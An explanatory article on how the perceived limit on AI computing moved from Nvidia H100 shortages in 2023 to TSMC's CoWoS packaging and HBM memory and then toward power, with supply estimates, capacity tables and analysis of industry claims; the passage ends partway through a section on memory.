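# How the perceived bottleneck in AI computing moved from GPUs to packaging to power, 2023–2025

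## From silicon wafer to running data centre: where a shortage can arise

Training and running AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips, housed in buildings that need a great deal of electricity. In 2023, people in the industry named the H100, the leading AI chip of the American designer Nvidia, as the main limit on AI computing. By 2025, their attention had moved first to the packaging and memory that go into such chips, and then to electricity and powered buildings.

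The *perceived bottleneck* is the input that informed people publicly name as the main limit. It may not be the *binding constraint*, the one input whose increase would raise total output now. To tell the two apart, one needs to know something about what goes into a running data centre, who supplies it and how fast each supplier can expand.

### The chain in order

Nvidia's H100 is a GPU, one type of AI accelerator (a chip for the parallel arithmetic that trains and runs AI models). Google's TPU is another. Manufacturing begins with the front end, the stage in which a factory, or fab, makes circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers. Nvidia designs its chips but has them made by TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures other firms' designs). Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that TSMC controls about 90% of the world's most advanced front-end production. Processors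 for phones and personal computers are made on the same kind of production line.

The processor needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this by stacking memory chips, typically eight in 2023, on a controller chip and connecting them with wiring that runs vertically through the silicon. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the width of each stack's connection as 1,024 bits, sixteen times that of a standard memory module. The usual H100 has five working stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. But in mid-2023 SK Hynix held over 95% of the market for HBM3, the generation used in most H100s.

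Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC's method is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The processor and the memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a sheet of silicon about a tenth of a millimetre thick that carries the wiring between them. The interposer sits on a substrate, which connects the package to a circuit board. Ordinary circuit boards cannot carry wires as short and dense as HBM requires, so nearly all leading data-centre GPUs went through CoWoS in 2023, which gave TSMC control of the packaging as well as the processors.

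AI companies' share of demand differs sharply between these steps. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. An AI company that wants more processors can, in principle, bid for wafers that would otherwise go into phones, but almost no CoWoS or HBM capacity is available to divert from other uses. Epoch AI infers that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

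Assemblers next mount the finished packages on boards and install the boards in racks, with networking and cooling. This step has many suppliers of its own. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, SemiAnalysis's chief executive, Dylan Patel, said that when Nvidia kept asking for more chips, TSMC checked whether circuit-board makers, including Nvidia's Chinese supplier Victory Giant, had enough capacity. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that he had looked at the supply of racks and cooling systems and found it "so far, so good".

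The racks go into a warm shell, a data-centre building that already has power and cooling. Hyperscalers, which run very large cloud data centres, control much of this space. They include Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. Specialist cloud firms such as CoreWeave control some of the rest. The useful measure of a shell is its critical IT power, the electrical capacity available to computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead.

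A data centre gets its electricity from the grid or from generators on site. American grid operators run a first-come, first-served queue for connections, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. The operator models the grid at peak demand to find which lines would overload, and the utility then builds the upgrades. Some developers generate their own power while they wait. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, it could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid, so it installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Turbine production is also concentrated, with Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and Mitsubishi Heavy making more than 70% of gas turbines, according to Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch*, which summarises a Bloomberg report.

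### Capacity as a minimum

A processor without memory does no computing, and neither does a finished accelerator with nowhere to plug it in. Running capacity therefore equals the smallest of the inputs, once one counts them all in the same unit:

running capacity = min(processors, memory, packaging, powered space)

The numbers in the following example are invented. One unit is whatever a single accelerator needs.

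| Invented case | Processors | Memory | Packaging | Powered space | Running capacity | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 90 | 80 | 120 | 80 | Packaging |
| Packaging doubles | 100 | 90 | 160 | 120 | 90 | Memory |
| Processors and memory also grow | 140 | 150 | 160 | 120 | 120 | Power |

At the start, packaging limits output, so adding memory or a new power station would not increase it. Doubling the packaging lines raises output by only an eighth, from 80 to 90, because memory then becomes the limit. An observer who named packaging, then memory, then power as the bottleneck would have been right each time. The bottleneck moved because suppliers relieved each shortage, so a change in the accepted bottleneck does not by itself show that earlier assessments were wrong.

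Suppliers plan with this rule in mind. According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, TSMC bases its CoWoS expansion on the number of wafers it expects to have, because packaging lines would stand idle without them.

To compare supplies of different inputs, analysts often convert them into gigawatts of data-centre power. Patel estimated that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation due in late 2026, requires about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from its 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of memory. Analysts can use such figures to estimate whether the world would run out of wafers or powered buildings first.

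An actual supply chain is more flexible than the formula. Companies can stockpile. Patel and colleagues reported that in 2023 Nvidia ordered processor wafers well ahead of need, and TSMC stored them almost complete until it had room to package them. Buyers can also draw supply away from other industries. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving 5% of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI would allow about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs, provided memory and packaging were available. The amount of each input needed per chip also changes. Rubin carries 50% more HBM than Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, so the same memory output serves fewer chips, and memory can become scarce even while its production is rising.

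### How fast each step can grow

Packaging has become the quickest of the chipmaking steps to expand. In September 2024, the market researcher TrendForce reported Jun He, a TSMC vice president, as saying that the company had cut the time to build an advanced packaging plant from three to five years to two at most. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Speeds Advanced Packaging Ramp to Three Quarters, Stresses Local Equipment* (2025) reports that a year later he spoke of cases in which TSMC had to expand within one year, or reach peak output within three quarters. Building a plant and bringing its lines up to full output are different tasks, so it is hard to measure how much TSMC improved over that year. The industry estimates that Epoch AI uses imply that TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity grew four- to sixfold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025.

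Expanding processor wafer production takes much longer. A fab needs cleanrooms, very large halls with almost no dust in the air, before any machines can go in. *TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026) quotes Wei as saying on an April 2026 call that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to bring up to volume. In January 2026, Wei had told analysts that the $52–56 billion TSMC planned to invest that year would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. He was aiming to increase supply in 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC could only increase output from its existing fabs.

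Memory fabs follow a similar timetable. In April 2024, SK Hynix said its M15X fab could open by the end of 2025 if construction started at once (The Asia Business Daily, *SK Hynix "M15X to Open by End of 2025"*). It opened slightly early, in October 2025, and the company expected it to add to HBM output from 2026 (The Asia Business Daily, *SK Hynix "M15X Opens Ahead of Schedule"*, 2025). A site that starts from scratch takes longer. SK Hynix's board approved another HBM and memory fab in August 2026, and the target for its first cleanroom is June 2029 (The Motley Fool, *SK Hynix Approved $38 Billion of New Memory Fabs*).

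Estimates of how long a data centre takes to build depend on what counts as finished. Patel said a data centre takes less than a year and that Amazon has built some in eight months. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, which tracks very large American campuses through satellite images and permits, finds build times from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Those campuses are expected to reach a gigawatt each, and an operator can fill the first buildings long before the last one is ready.

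Lead times vary most for power. Manufacturing Dive puts the wait for a grid connection at three to seven years. Works in Progress gives a median wait of 55 months in 2023, up from under 20 in 2005, but those figures are for power plants that want to sell electricity, so they are only indirect evidence about data centres that want to buy it. The queues also exaggerate demand, because developers apply for the same project in several places. In October 2025 data centres were seeking 143.5 gigawatts of connections to the Texas grid, where the record for total demand was 85.9 gigawatts.

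Gas turbines let customers avoid the queue only if they ordered early. A Siemens Energy sales executive said in April 2026 that the company was filling orders for 2030 and 2031 (Argus, *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog*, 2026). Mitsubishi Power's regional head said delivery took five years across the industry (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). EUCI, an energy-industry outlet, reported a wait of about three years at Siemens Energy in 2026. Turbine size probably explains some of the difference. Smaller turbines derived from aircraft engines can start sooner, but Tom's Hardware's *Turbine shortage threatens AI datacenters as wait times stretch into 2030* reports that makers were giving many new orders for them slots between 2028 and 2030.

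These figures cast some doubt on Patel's view that power, like packaging and buildings, is a "shorter lead time" item than chips, because a large turbine or a grid connection can take as long to obtain as a fab takes to build. His view is easier to defend if one considers the alternatives. A developer can look for another site, grid or kind of generator, whereas a buyer of leading-edge wafers has little choice but TSMC. Cloud companies also told Wei that they had begun planning their power supply five or six years earlier.

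Lead time determines how long a shortage lasts and how far ahead somebody has to foresee it, but not which input is scarce today. Packaging capacity was fairly quick to expand, yet it could hold up AI chips in 2023 because demand jumped before TSMC had built for it. Conversely, a company with enough electricity for its current chips may be right to worry about electricity for 2028, since an order placed in 2027 could be too late. Patel said that Google's 2026 investment budget already included deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Such deposits are a sensible response to a future shortage, but they are weak evidence that power was limiting Google in 2026.

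### Three claims about scarcity, and who makes them

The word "bottleneck" covers at least three different claims. One is that buyers cannot get an input now, which delivery dates or idle stocks of the other inputs can confirm or refute. Wei made this kind of claim in TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), when he said that the front end had no problem but CoWoS capacity was very tight.

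A claim that a particular input will run short next is a forecast, and it depends on how fast everything else grows. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues named memory as the next big constraint, while treating TSMC's wafers as one of the biggest present ones. In the invented example, the same forecast about memory would be correct at the start and useful to anyone about to sign a memory contract, even though extra memory on that day would not increase output.

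Patel's candidate for X in "X caps growth to 2030" is the output of the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on wafers. He estimates that a gigawatt of AI chips requires about two million wafer passes through these machines. One machine handles roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or some 590,000 passes a year, so making a gigawatt of chips a year takes about three and a half machines. He expects the world to have around 700 machines by the end of the decade, enough for 200 gigawatts of chips a year if AI took all their output. The calculation leaves out improvements in the machines' speed. A ceiling like this can be real without limiting anyone in 2026, and Patel noted that it left room for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to get the gigawatt a week he wants in 2030.

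Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish between a current shortage, a predicted shortage and a limit with no stated date. Works in Progress quotes three executives to show that AI companies need more power than they can get. Mark Zuckerberg's remark that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy is about what Meta can obtain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was making a prediction when he said that every future data centre will be power-limited. Sam Altman told Congress that the abundance of energy will limit the abundance of AI, but did not say when.

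What people identify as the bottleneck also depends on their place in the supply chain. A chip seller such as Nvidia knows its own orders and its suppliers' capacity, but knows less directly whether a customer's building will be ready. A cloud company notices whichever delivery is late at its own sites, as Microsoft did when it had chips but no powered space to install them. Wei knows first-hand how many wafers TSMC cannot supply. In January 2026 he believed that America had abundant power, partly because cloud companies had told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and that he should ignore everything else. They were asking him for more capacity at the time, so they had a reason to emphasise the silicon shortage.

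Sellers of a scarce product benefit when buyers expect it to stay scarce, which is a reason for caution about SK Hynix's forecast of a memory shortage through 2030, reported in The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). However, the company is also spending heavily on new fabs. Analysts can compare the whole chain more easily than any single supplier can, but many of them make their living by selling that comparison. When his interviewer asked how many gigawatts Google would have by the end of 2027, Patel replied, "Buy my data." Epoch AI gives its data and methods away, so outsiders can check its reasoning, but it has to infer most chip volumes from companies' revenue and assumed prices because the companies do not publish the counts.

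## 2023: the shortage of H100 chips and the "GPU-poor"

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a rush to build AI products, and by the following spring there were not enough Nvidia chips to meet demand. "We're so short on GPUs, the less people use our products, the better," OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He was answering Senator Jon Ossoff, who had just warned him about companies that design products to maximise screen time (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). Altman had a reason to stress the shortage, because it supported his claim that OpenAI was not trying to keep people on ChatGPT.

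He gave more detail at a private meeting with about 20 developers in London that month. Raza Habib, who ran the London start-up Humanloop, published an account of the meeting, then removed it at OpenAI's request. Habib wrote that the lack of GPUs was delaying OpenAI's short-term plans, according to *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (Kahn, 2023). Most GPT-4 customers could submit only 8,000 tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word) at a time, and few had the 32,000-token version that OpenAI had announced in March. The Decoder's *Great news for Nvidia* reports that the shortage also held back private models for large customers and the service for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular use. The fine-tuning delay was also partly due to OpenAI's software, which did not yet use low-rank adaptation, a method that needs less computing power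 and that open-source developers had already adopted.

Companies that rented their chips had similar trouble. In April, The Information reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle were rationing GPU servers and that some customers were waiting months, according to Slashdot's *AI Developers Stymied by Server Shortage at AWS, Microsoft, Google*. Start-ups that wanted to use Oracle's cloud learned that Elon Musk had taken much of its spare capacity for xAI. Musk complained on 23 May that GPUs were "considerably harder to get than drugs", according to Mint's *THE AI BOOM RUNS ON CHIPS BUT THEIR SUPPLY TRAILS DEMAND* (2023). In July, Fortune (2023) reported that he was willing to spend well over $1 billion on Dojo, Tesla's own supercomputer, because Nvidia could not deliver enough A100s, the generation before the H100. A smaller company, Docugami, applied for a government grant that came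 with access to chips, and two of its scientists used old video-gaming chips, according to OODA Loop's *The Desperate Hunt for the A.I. Boom's Most Indispensable Prize* (2023).

Resale prices rose too. On 14 April, CNBC (2023) found at least eight H100s on eBay at $39,995 to just under $46,000. That was roughly 30 to 50% more than the $30,603 a retailer was charging for one version at about that time, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Everyone and Their Dog is Buying GPUs,' Musk Says*. However, the eBay figures were asking prices for a handful of single cards, and most large buyers wanted complete eight-GPU servers.

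### Pascal's estimate of demand

The best-known attempt to measure the shortage was *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023), a post published that summer on the website GPU Utils. It drew on conversations with mostly anonymous executives at cloud companies and GPU suppliers. They said that Microsoft's and Google's clouds were effectively out of capacity for anyone seeking hundreds or thousands of H100s, and that Amazon's was close to it. A start-up that ordered 5,000 might get 2,000 to 4,000 after four or five months and the rest after about six.

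The post spread quickly. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher, shared it and called who was getting H100s the "top gossip" of Silicon Valley, according to VentureBeat. Microsoft had also just added GPUs to the risks listed in its annual report. The report is better evidence than gossip because companies can face legal trouble for misleading investors.

Pascal then guessed how many H100s the main buyers wanted:

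| Buyers | H100s wanted |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50,000 |
| Inflection, a chatbot start-up | 22,000 |
| Meta | 25,000 or 100,000 |
| Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Amazon and Oracle, 30,000 each | 120,000 |
| CoreWeave, Lambda and other specialist clouds | 100,000 |
| The start-ups Anthropic, Helsing, Mistral and Character, 10,000 each | 40,000 |
| Total | 357,000 or 432,000 |

He put the total at about 432,000 chips, worth some $15 billion at $35,000 each. His first guess for Meta was "maybe 25k", but he added that he had heard it wanted 100,000 or more. The 432,000 total requires the higher figure, since using 25,000 for Meta gives 357,000 chips, or $12.5 billion.

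Pascal also admitted that he had counted some chips twice, once for the cloud company that would buy them and again for the AI company that would rent them. OpenAI, for example, rented from Azure, so up to 30,000 of the 50,000 H100s listed for OpenAI could be the same chips as Azure's 30,000. The other five AI start-ups in the table wanted 62,000 in total. If all of these chips came from clouds on the list, 92,000 were counted twice, and the corrected total is between 265,000 and 340,000 H100s, depending on the figure used for Meta. But Pascal left out Chinese companies and banks, so true demand may have been higher than his list suggests.

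He also described the total as *excess* demand, meaning chips that buyers wanted and could not get, but some of those orders were already being filled. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, told Pascal that the company would have 22,000 H100s running by December, the full number listed for it. The estimate roughly measures how many chips large buyers hoped to have, but not how far supply fell short.

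### How Nvidia shared out the chips

Pascal thought Nvidia was rationing its chips mainly by choosing whom to supply, though it was also raising prices to some extent to curb demand. Each customer had an allocation. A cloud company could get a larger one by naming the AI company that would use the chips, if Nvidia liked that company. Nvidia also favored well-known companies, promising start-ups, and buyers who committed to large orders and paid more up front.

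Pascal suspected that Nvidia also favoured cloud companies that were not designing rival chips, and an executive at a specialist cloud company agreed. Both called this speculation, but there is some evidence for it. CoreWeave, which made no chips and had Nvidia as an investor, had booked 35,000 to 40,000 H100s by Pascal's estimate, while Google Cloud had booked about 25,000. CoreWeave's Brannin McBee told VentureBeat that AI labs had been using its H100s since April, and that Google and Amazon would not offer them until the last quarter. McBee was promoting his own company, however, and CoreWeave may simply have moved faster.

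Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave a different account in February 2024. "We allocate fairly," he told analysts, adding that Nvidia tried not to send chips to customers whose data centres were not ready for them (Insider Monkey, *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*). This is sensible, but it favours companies that already have data centres with power.

Rationing encouraged buyers to order early. Suppose a company needs 1,000 GPUs now and expects to need another 1,000 next year. If chips arrive within a few weeks, it can wait to order the second batch. If the wait is most of a year, or if it fears that Nvidia will give its place to another buyer, it orders all 2,000 today. This lengthens the wait for everyone behind it and gives them more reason to order early too. An executive at a specialist cloud company told Pascal that scarcity made GPUs look like a lasting advantage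 over competitors, so companies hoarded them and made the scarcity worse. Pascal also reported that some companies were ordering chips they did not yet need.

Part of the shortage in 2023 therefore came from buyers ordering chips they wouldn't need until 2024. Nobody outside Nvidia could tell how large that part was, because orders placed out of fear looked the same as other orders.

### Was there a shortage at all?

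Charlie Boyle, who ran Nvidia's DGX server business, told VentureBeat in August 2023 that the company was "building plenty". He said cloud providers seemed to have no H100s because they had already promised their supply to customers. He also said that people who spoke of a GPU shortage meant a backlog of some other component on the board, and he predicted that talk of a shortage would eventually give way to the reality that "somebody did bad planning".

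Nvidia was certainly selling far more than before. The quarterly results that Nvidia (2023) and its later releases give for data-centre products are as follows:

| Quarter | Data-centre revenue | Multiple of February–April 2023 | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2023 | $4.28 billion | 1.0 | Nvidia, May 2023 |
| May–July 2023 | $10.32 billion | 2.4 | Nvidia, August 2023 |
| August–October 2023 | $14.51 billion | 3.4 | Nvidia, November 2023 |
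| November 2023–January 2024 | $18.4 billion | 4.3 | Nvidia, February 2024 |
| February–April 2024 | $22.6 billion | 5.3 | Nvidia, May 2024 |

Pascal had expected about $8 billion for May to July, so he underestimated how fast Nvidia could expand. The number of H100s can't be calculated from the figures because they include networking equipment and other chips. But in Latent Space's *The State of Silicon and the GPU Poors* (2023), a November podcast, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis put output at about 400,000 H100s in one quarter of 2023 and 530,000 in the next. If he was right, Nvidia was by then making roughly as many H100s in three months as all the buyers on Pascal's list had wanted.

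Boyle was right about production, but a company can produce a lot and still not meet demand. A cloud provider that had promised all its H100s to customers would have ordered more if Nvidia had had any to spare. In February 2024, Huang said he expected demand to exceed supply all year, CIO Dive reports. Boyle's point about components is more convincing. Pascal found that waits were much longer for eight-GPU servers than for four-GPU ones. Both use the same kind of chip, so something other than the H100 itself may have delayed the larger servers, although low demand for the smaller ones could also explain the difference.

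### The GPU-rich and the GPU-poor

Supply was growing quickly but unevenly, so some organisations had tens of thousands of GPUs while others struggled to find a few hundred. In *Google Gemini Eats The World*, published by SemiAnalysis on 28 August 2023, Patel and Nishball (2023) called these groups the "GPU-rich" and the "GPU-poor". They described the GPU-rich as a handful of firms with more than 20,000 A100s or H100s, and listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, X and Meta as having the most computing power per researcher. They considered Google the richest because it had its own TPUs as well as Nvidia's chips.

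The GPU-poor included most start-ups and open-source researchers, along with Europe's AI companies and government-backed supercomputers. Patel and Nishball also put some famous firms in this group: Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Databricks and Together, which help businesses train and run their own. These firms had thousands of H100s on the way, but Patel and Nishball thought that was too few for the customers the firms hoped to serve. Nvidia was selling a competing service with several times as many GPUs.

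In the essay, Patel and Nishball directed most of their scorn at how the GPU-poor spent their time. Many researchers were working out how to fine-tune models on chips with too little memory. Others trained small models on the output of large ones to climb public leaderboards, whose tests rewarded style over accuracy. They mostly used dense models, in which every part works on every token, and neglected sparse models, which use only some parts for each token and so need less computation. Patel and Nishball wanted the GPU-poor to build better tests and larger training datasets, and to find efficient ways to serve many customised models from the same hardware.

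Their argument depended on the shortage easing. They wrote that the world would have more than 3.5 million H100s by the end of 2024, so tricks for coping with a few weak chips would matter little commercially. But they expected the new chips to go mainly to companies that were already rich. "GPU-poor" described a company's share of the world's computing power, so a company could stay GPU-poor long after H100s became easy to buy.

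The label caught on partly because researchers were already comparing themselves by GPU count. Patel and Nishball reported that researchers bragged about how many GPUs they had and that Meta used its GPU count to recruit. Altman publicized the essay further by joking that Google had got SemiAnalysis to publish Google's internal marketing and recruiting chart. By November, people were wearing "GPU poor" and "GPU rich" hats at conferences, according to Latent Space.

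The podcast's hosts largely accepted the division but were more hopeful about the GPU-poor. They argued that small companies could still do well by adapting open models to particular customers and by improving their training data, as the French start-up Mistral had done. They also calculated that with 1,000 GPUs, the most that Hugging Face's new training service offered, a company could train a model like Meta's largest Llama 2 in about 43 days for some $2 million, although Meta was already preparing a successor with far more chips. Patel said on the podcast that he wanted open source to win and was objecting to wasted effort. Sid Sheth, whose company d-Matrix was developing chips to run AI models cheaply, told CNN (2023) that the shortage would be "a blessing in disguise" because it forced people to use computing power more carefully.

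Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a critic of large technology companies, saw the same concentration as a problem of corporate power. In an interview that Kahn quotes, she said that open-source AI did not make the field democratic or competitive, because only the largest companies could afford to train the largest models.

### The shortage eases in early 2024

Some industry experts had told CNN that supply might take two or three years to catch up, but it improved much sooner for many buyers. By early 2024, the wait for H100s had fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them*, which cites The Information. Some companies were cutting their orders or reselling chips because unused ones were expensive to keep. Amazon had also started letting customers book GPUs for short periods,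 which gave them less reason to own any.

The reselling is the best evidence for the hoarding loop. Companies had bought more chips than they could use while supply was scarce, and resold some once they could rely on getting more later. But the reselling does not show that most of the earlier demand was false. Nvidia's data-centre revenue kept rising as waits fell, and H100 prices had not come down.

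Developers of the largest models were still short of GPUs, because they needed tens or hundreds of thousands of them in one place. Musk said in April 2024 that Tesla, with 35,000 H100s installed, was "no longer training-constrained" (Benzinga's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Says He Feels 'Like A Wince'*). Yet that September, Fortune (2024) reported that Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said he and Musk had begged Huang for more GPUs over dinner.

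A retired semiconductor professional had already told Pascal that CoWoS packaging limited how many H100s Nvidia could make in 2023. "Wafer starts are not the bottleneck at TSMC," the person said, referring to the number of wafers that enter production.

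## 2023–2024: packaging and memory as the limit behind the chips

Patel and colleagues made the same diagnosis in SemiAnalysis on 5 July 2023, writing that Nvidia had no trouble getting processor wafers, but that HBM was in limited supply and CoWoS was the real bottleneck. On TSMC's earnings call of 20 July, C. C. Wei said that CoWoS was tight and the front end was not. Three weeks after the first article, *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) called CoWoS the main limit on AI accelerators.

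In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told Nikkei that customers faced "the shortage of our CoWoS capacity", not a shortage of AI chips. He said TSMC was meeting about 80% of customers' needs and expected the shortage to ease in a year and a half (Shilov, *TSMC*, 2023). Liu had little reason to blame his own company's packaging capacity if something else was causing the shortage.

The H100 shortage and the packaging shortage were the same shortage. Buyers could not get enough GPUs because processors at TSMC were waiting to be packaged. People outside the chip industry took up the packaging explanation later, so the packaging shortage looks like a second one that followed the first.

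Liu's 80% is a rough figure. That same week he blamed the shortage on a sudden threefold rise in demand for CoWoS, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023). To meet 80% of the tripled demand, TSMC would have needed capacity for 2.4 times the old demand. It may have had that much if its lines were fairly empty when the rise began, or Liu may have been counting only the orders that TSMC had accepted.

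### Why packaging ran short while wafers did not

TSMC as a whole was short of work in mid-2023. On the July call, it forecast that revenue would fall by about 10% that year because almost every market except AI was weak. Server AI processors brought in only about 6% of revenue. Patel and colleagues reported that TSMC was using less than 70% of its capacity for the 5-nanometre process, which runs in the same factory that makes the H100's processor. Nvidia filled some of the idle lines by ordering early, which got it a slightly better price.

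The unfinished wafers that TSMC stored for Nvidia are good physical evidence that the processors themselves were not the limit, since a company short of processors would have none to store. They don't show whether packaging or memory was the tighter limit, because a finished chip needs both.

A hypothetical example shows why the same rise in AI demand strained packaging more than wafer production. Suppose a foundry's wafer lines are 70% full, with AI chips taking 6% of total capacity. If AI demand triples, the lines become 82% full. Suppose the foundry's packaging lines are 80% full, with AI chips taking 60% of total capacity. The same tripling would require twice as much packaging capacity as the foundry has.

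AI already took most CoWoS packaging capacity, though some networking chips, supercomputers and reprogrammable chips also needed it. Patel and colleagues thought AI had used up the remaining spare capacity in the first quarter of 2023. This changed little as the packaging lines grew. In January 2025 an analyst asked whether CoWoS would spread beyond AI, and TSMC replied that AI was the main driver for now, according to TechSoda's *TSMC 4Q24 earnings conference highlights*.

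Epoch AI found that four chip designers took over 90% of packaging and memory in 2025, but about 12% of advanced processors. It used a different measure for each, counting packaging in CoWoS wafers, HBM in dollars, and processors as a share of production on the 3- to 5-nanometre processes. It also shifted the dates, because a factory makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. On that basis, 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced processor wafers were available for the year's chips, but only about 600,000 CoWoS wafers.

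AI companies' large share of HBM purchases does not prove a shortage, because they would buy most of it even in a glut, since memory makers produce it mainly for AI chips. A supply can also run short when AI uses only a small share of it, as wafers did in 2026. Better evidence for 2025 is Wei's statement that April that TSMC's CoWoS lines were still fully loaded, according to the transcript in AllMind AI's *TSM Q1 2025 Earnings Call*.

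### Why other companies could not fill the gap

Patel and colleagues describe the three stages of CoWoS. TSMC first makes the interposer by etching deep holes into a blank wafer, filling them with copper to carry power and signals through the silicon, and building layers of wiring on top. It then sets tested processors and memory stacks on the wafer, bakes it to join the solder, seals the gaps with resin, and grinds the underside until the copper shows. Finally, it cuts the wafer into separate packages and fixes each one to a substrate.

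The first stage is close to ordinary chipmaking, which gives foundries an advantage. Specialist packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor could do similar work, but they had to buy the interposers from a foundry such as UMC. They also had less reason to take the risk. Shilov explains that they earn little on each package with several processors and eight memory stacks, and a mistake on one can cost them thousands of dollars, while a mistake on an ordinary package ruins one chip.

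TSMC had space to expand packaging. In June 2023 it had opened a packaging plant in Zhunan, Taiwan, which Patel and colleagues thought could eventually handle a million wafers a year across several packaging methods. But the plant still lacked most of the machines it needed, and TSMC was placing rush orders. Some smartphone packaging equipment could help with a few of the steps.

TSMC also had reason to be careful about how much packaging capacity it built. Asked in July how the company could tell whether AI demand was real, Liu said nobody could extrapolate from the "short-term frenzy". His worry was reasonable, since many buyers were hoarding GPUs. Even in October 2024, packaging brought in only about 7–9% of TSMC's revenue, at a margin slightly below the company's average, according to TrendForce.

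Buyers could not avoid the shortage by switching from Nvidia to another chip designer, because AMD's accelerators, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips went through the same TSMC lines. In April 2024, an analyst asked Wei whether he would hold back some capacity for smaller customers. Wei said he wanted all of them to succeed, but added that it was easier to expand with long-term partners.

### From wafers to chips

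TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. In July 2023, 3D InCites, a website about chip packaging, cited press reports that capacity was 8,000 wafers a month and that TSMC planned to reach 11,000 by the end of 2023 and 14,500 to 16,600 by the end of 2024. The wafer counts for later dates in the table below are industry estimates used by Epoch AI.

TSMC and Nvidia also don't publish the number of packages per wafer, so it has to be estimated. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. The H100's processor takes up 814 of them, and the six positions around it, five for working memory and one for a blank, take up roughly 110 each. That makes about 1,470 square millimetres per package, so a wafer could hold at most 48. The real number is well below that because the interposer needs space between the chips, and rectangular packages leave unused space at the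 edge of a round wafer. The table assumes 30 good packages per wafer and that every line runs at full capacity.

| Date | CoWoS wafers a month | H100-size packages a month | H100-size packages a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 8,000 | 240,000 | 720,000 |
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 390,000–480,000 | 1.2–1.4 million |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 1.05–1.2 million | 3.2–3.6 million |
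| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.95–2.25 million | 5.9–6.8 million |

Nvidia's production plans suggest that the assumption of 30 packages per wafer is about right. Nvidia had reportedly booked 40% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for the coming year. With total capacity of 11,000 wafers a month and 30 packages per wafer, that share yields 396,000 packages a quarter, and Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia was working towards more than 400,000 H100s a quarter. The inputs are too rough to expect so close a match, since the 40% comes from a press report and Nvidia also packaged other chips.

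The rows for 2024 and 2025 overstate the number of accelerators because the chips got larger. Nvidia's Blackwell puts two large processors in one package. If a wafer held only 15 of these packages, the packaging lines running at the end of 2025 could have produced about 3 million a quarter.

If the estimates are comparable, TSMC expanded its packaging capacity much faster than the 2023 reports had suggested. By the end of 2023 it had reached roughly the level planned for the end of 2024, and it then more than doubled that, but the shortage continued.

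### Memory

HBM is hard to make because every layer of a stack has to work. If a manufacturer bonds each layer correctly 99% of the time, about 92% of its eight-layer stacks will be good, but only about 89% of its twelve-layer stacks, even if every memory chip was good beforehand. A fault that appears only after packaging can also waste the processor and the other stacks.

SK Hynix led the market because it had the most experience with stacking. Samsung planned to ship HBM3 in the second half of 2023. Micron had backed a rival design, the Hybrid Memory Cube, until 2018, and by mid-2023 it was still struggling to make the fastest grade of the generation before HBM3. It announced volume production of HBM3E, the successor to HBM3, in February 2024, although Patel and colleagues had doubted that it would ship leading-edge HBM that early.

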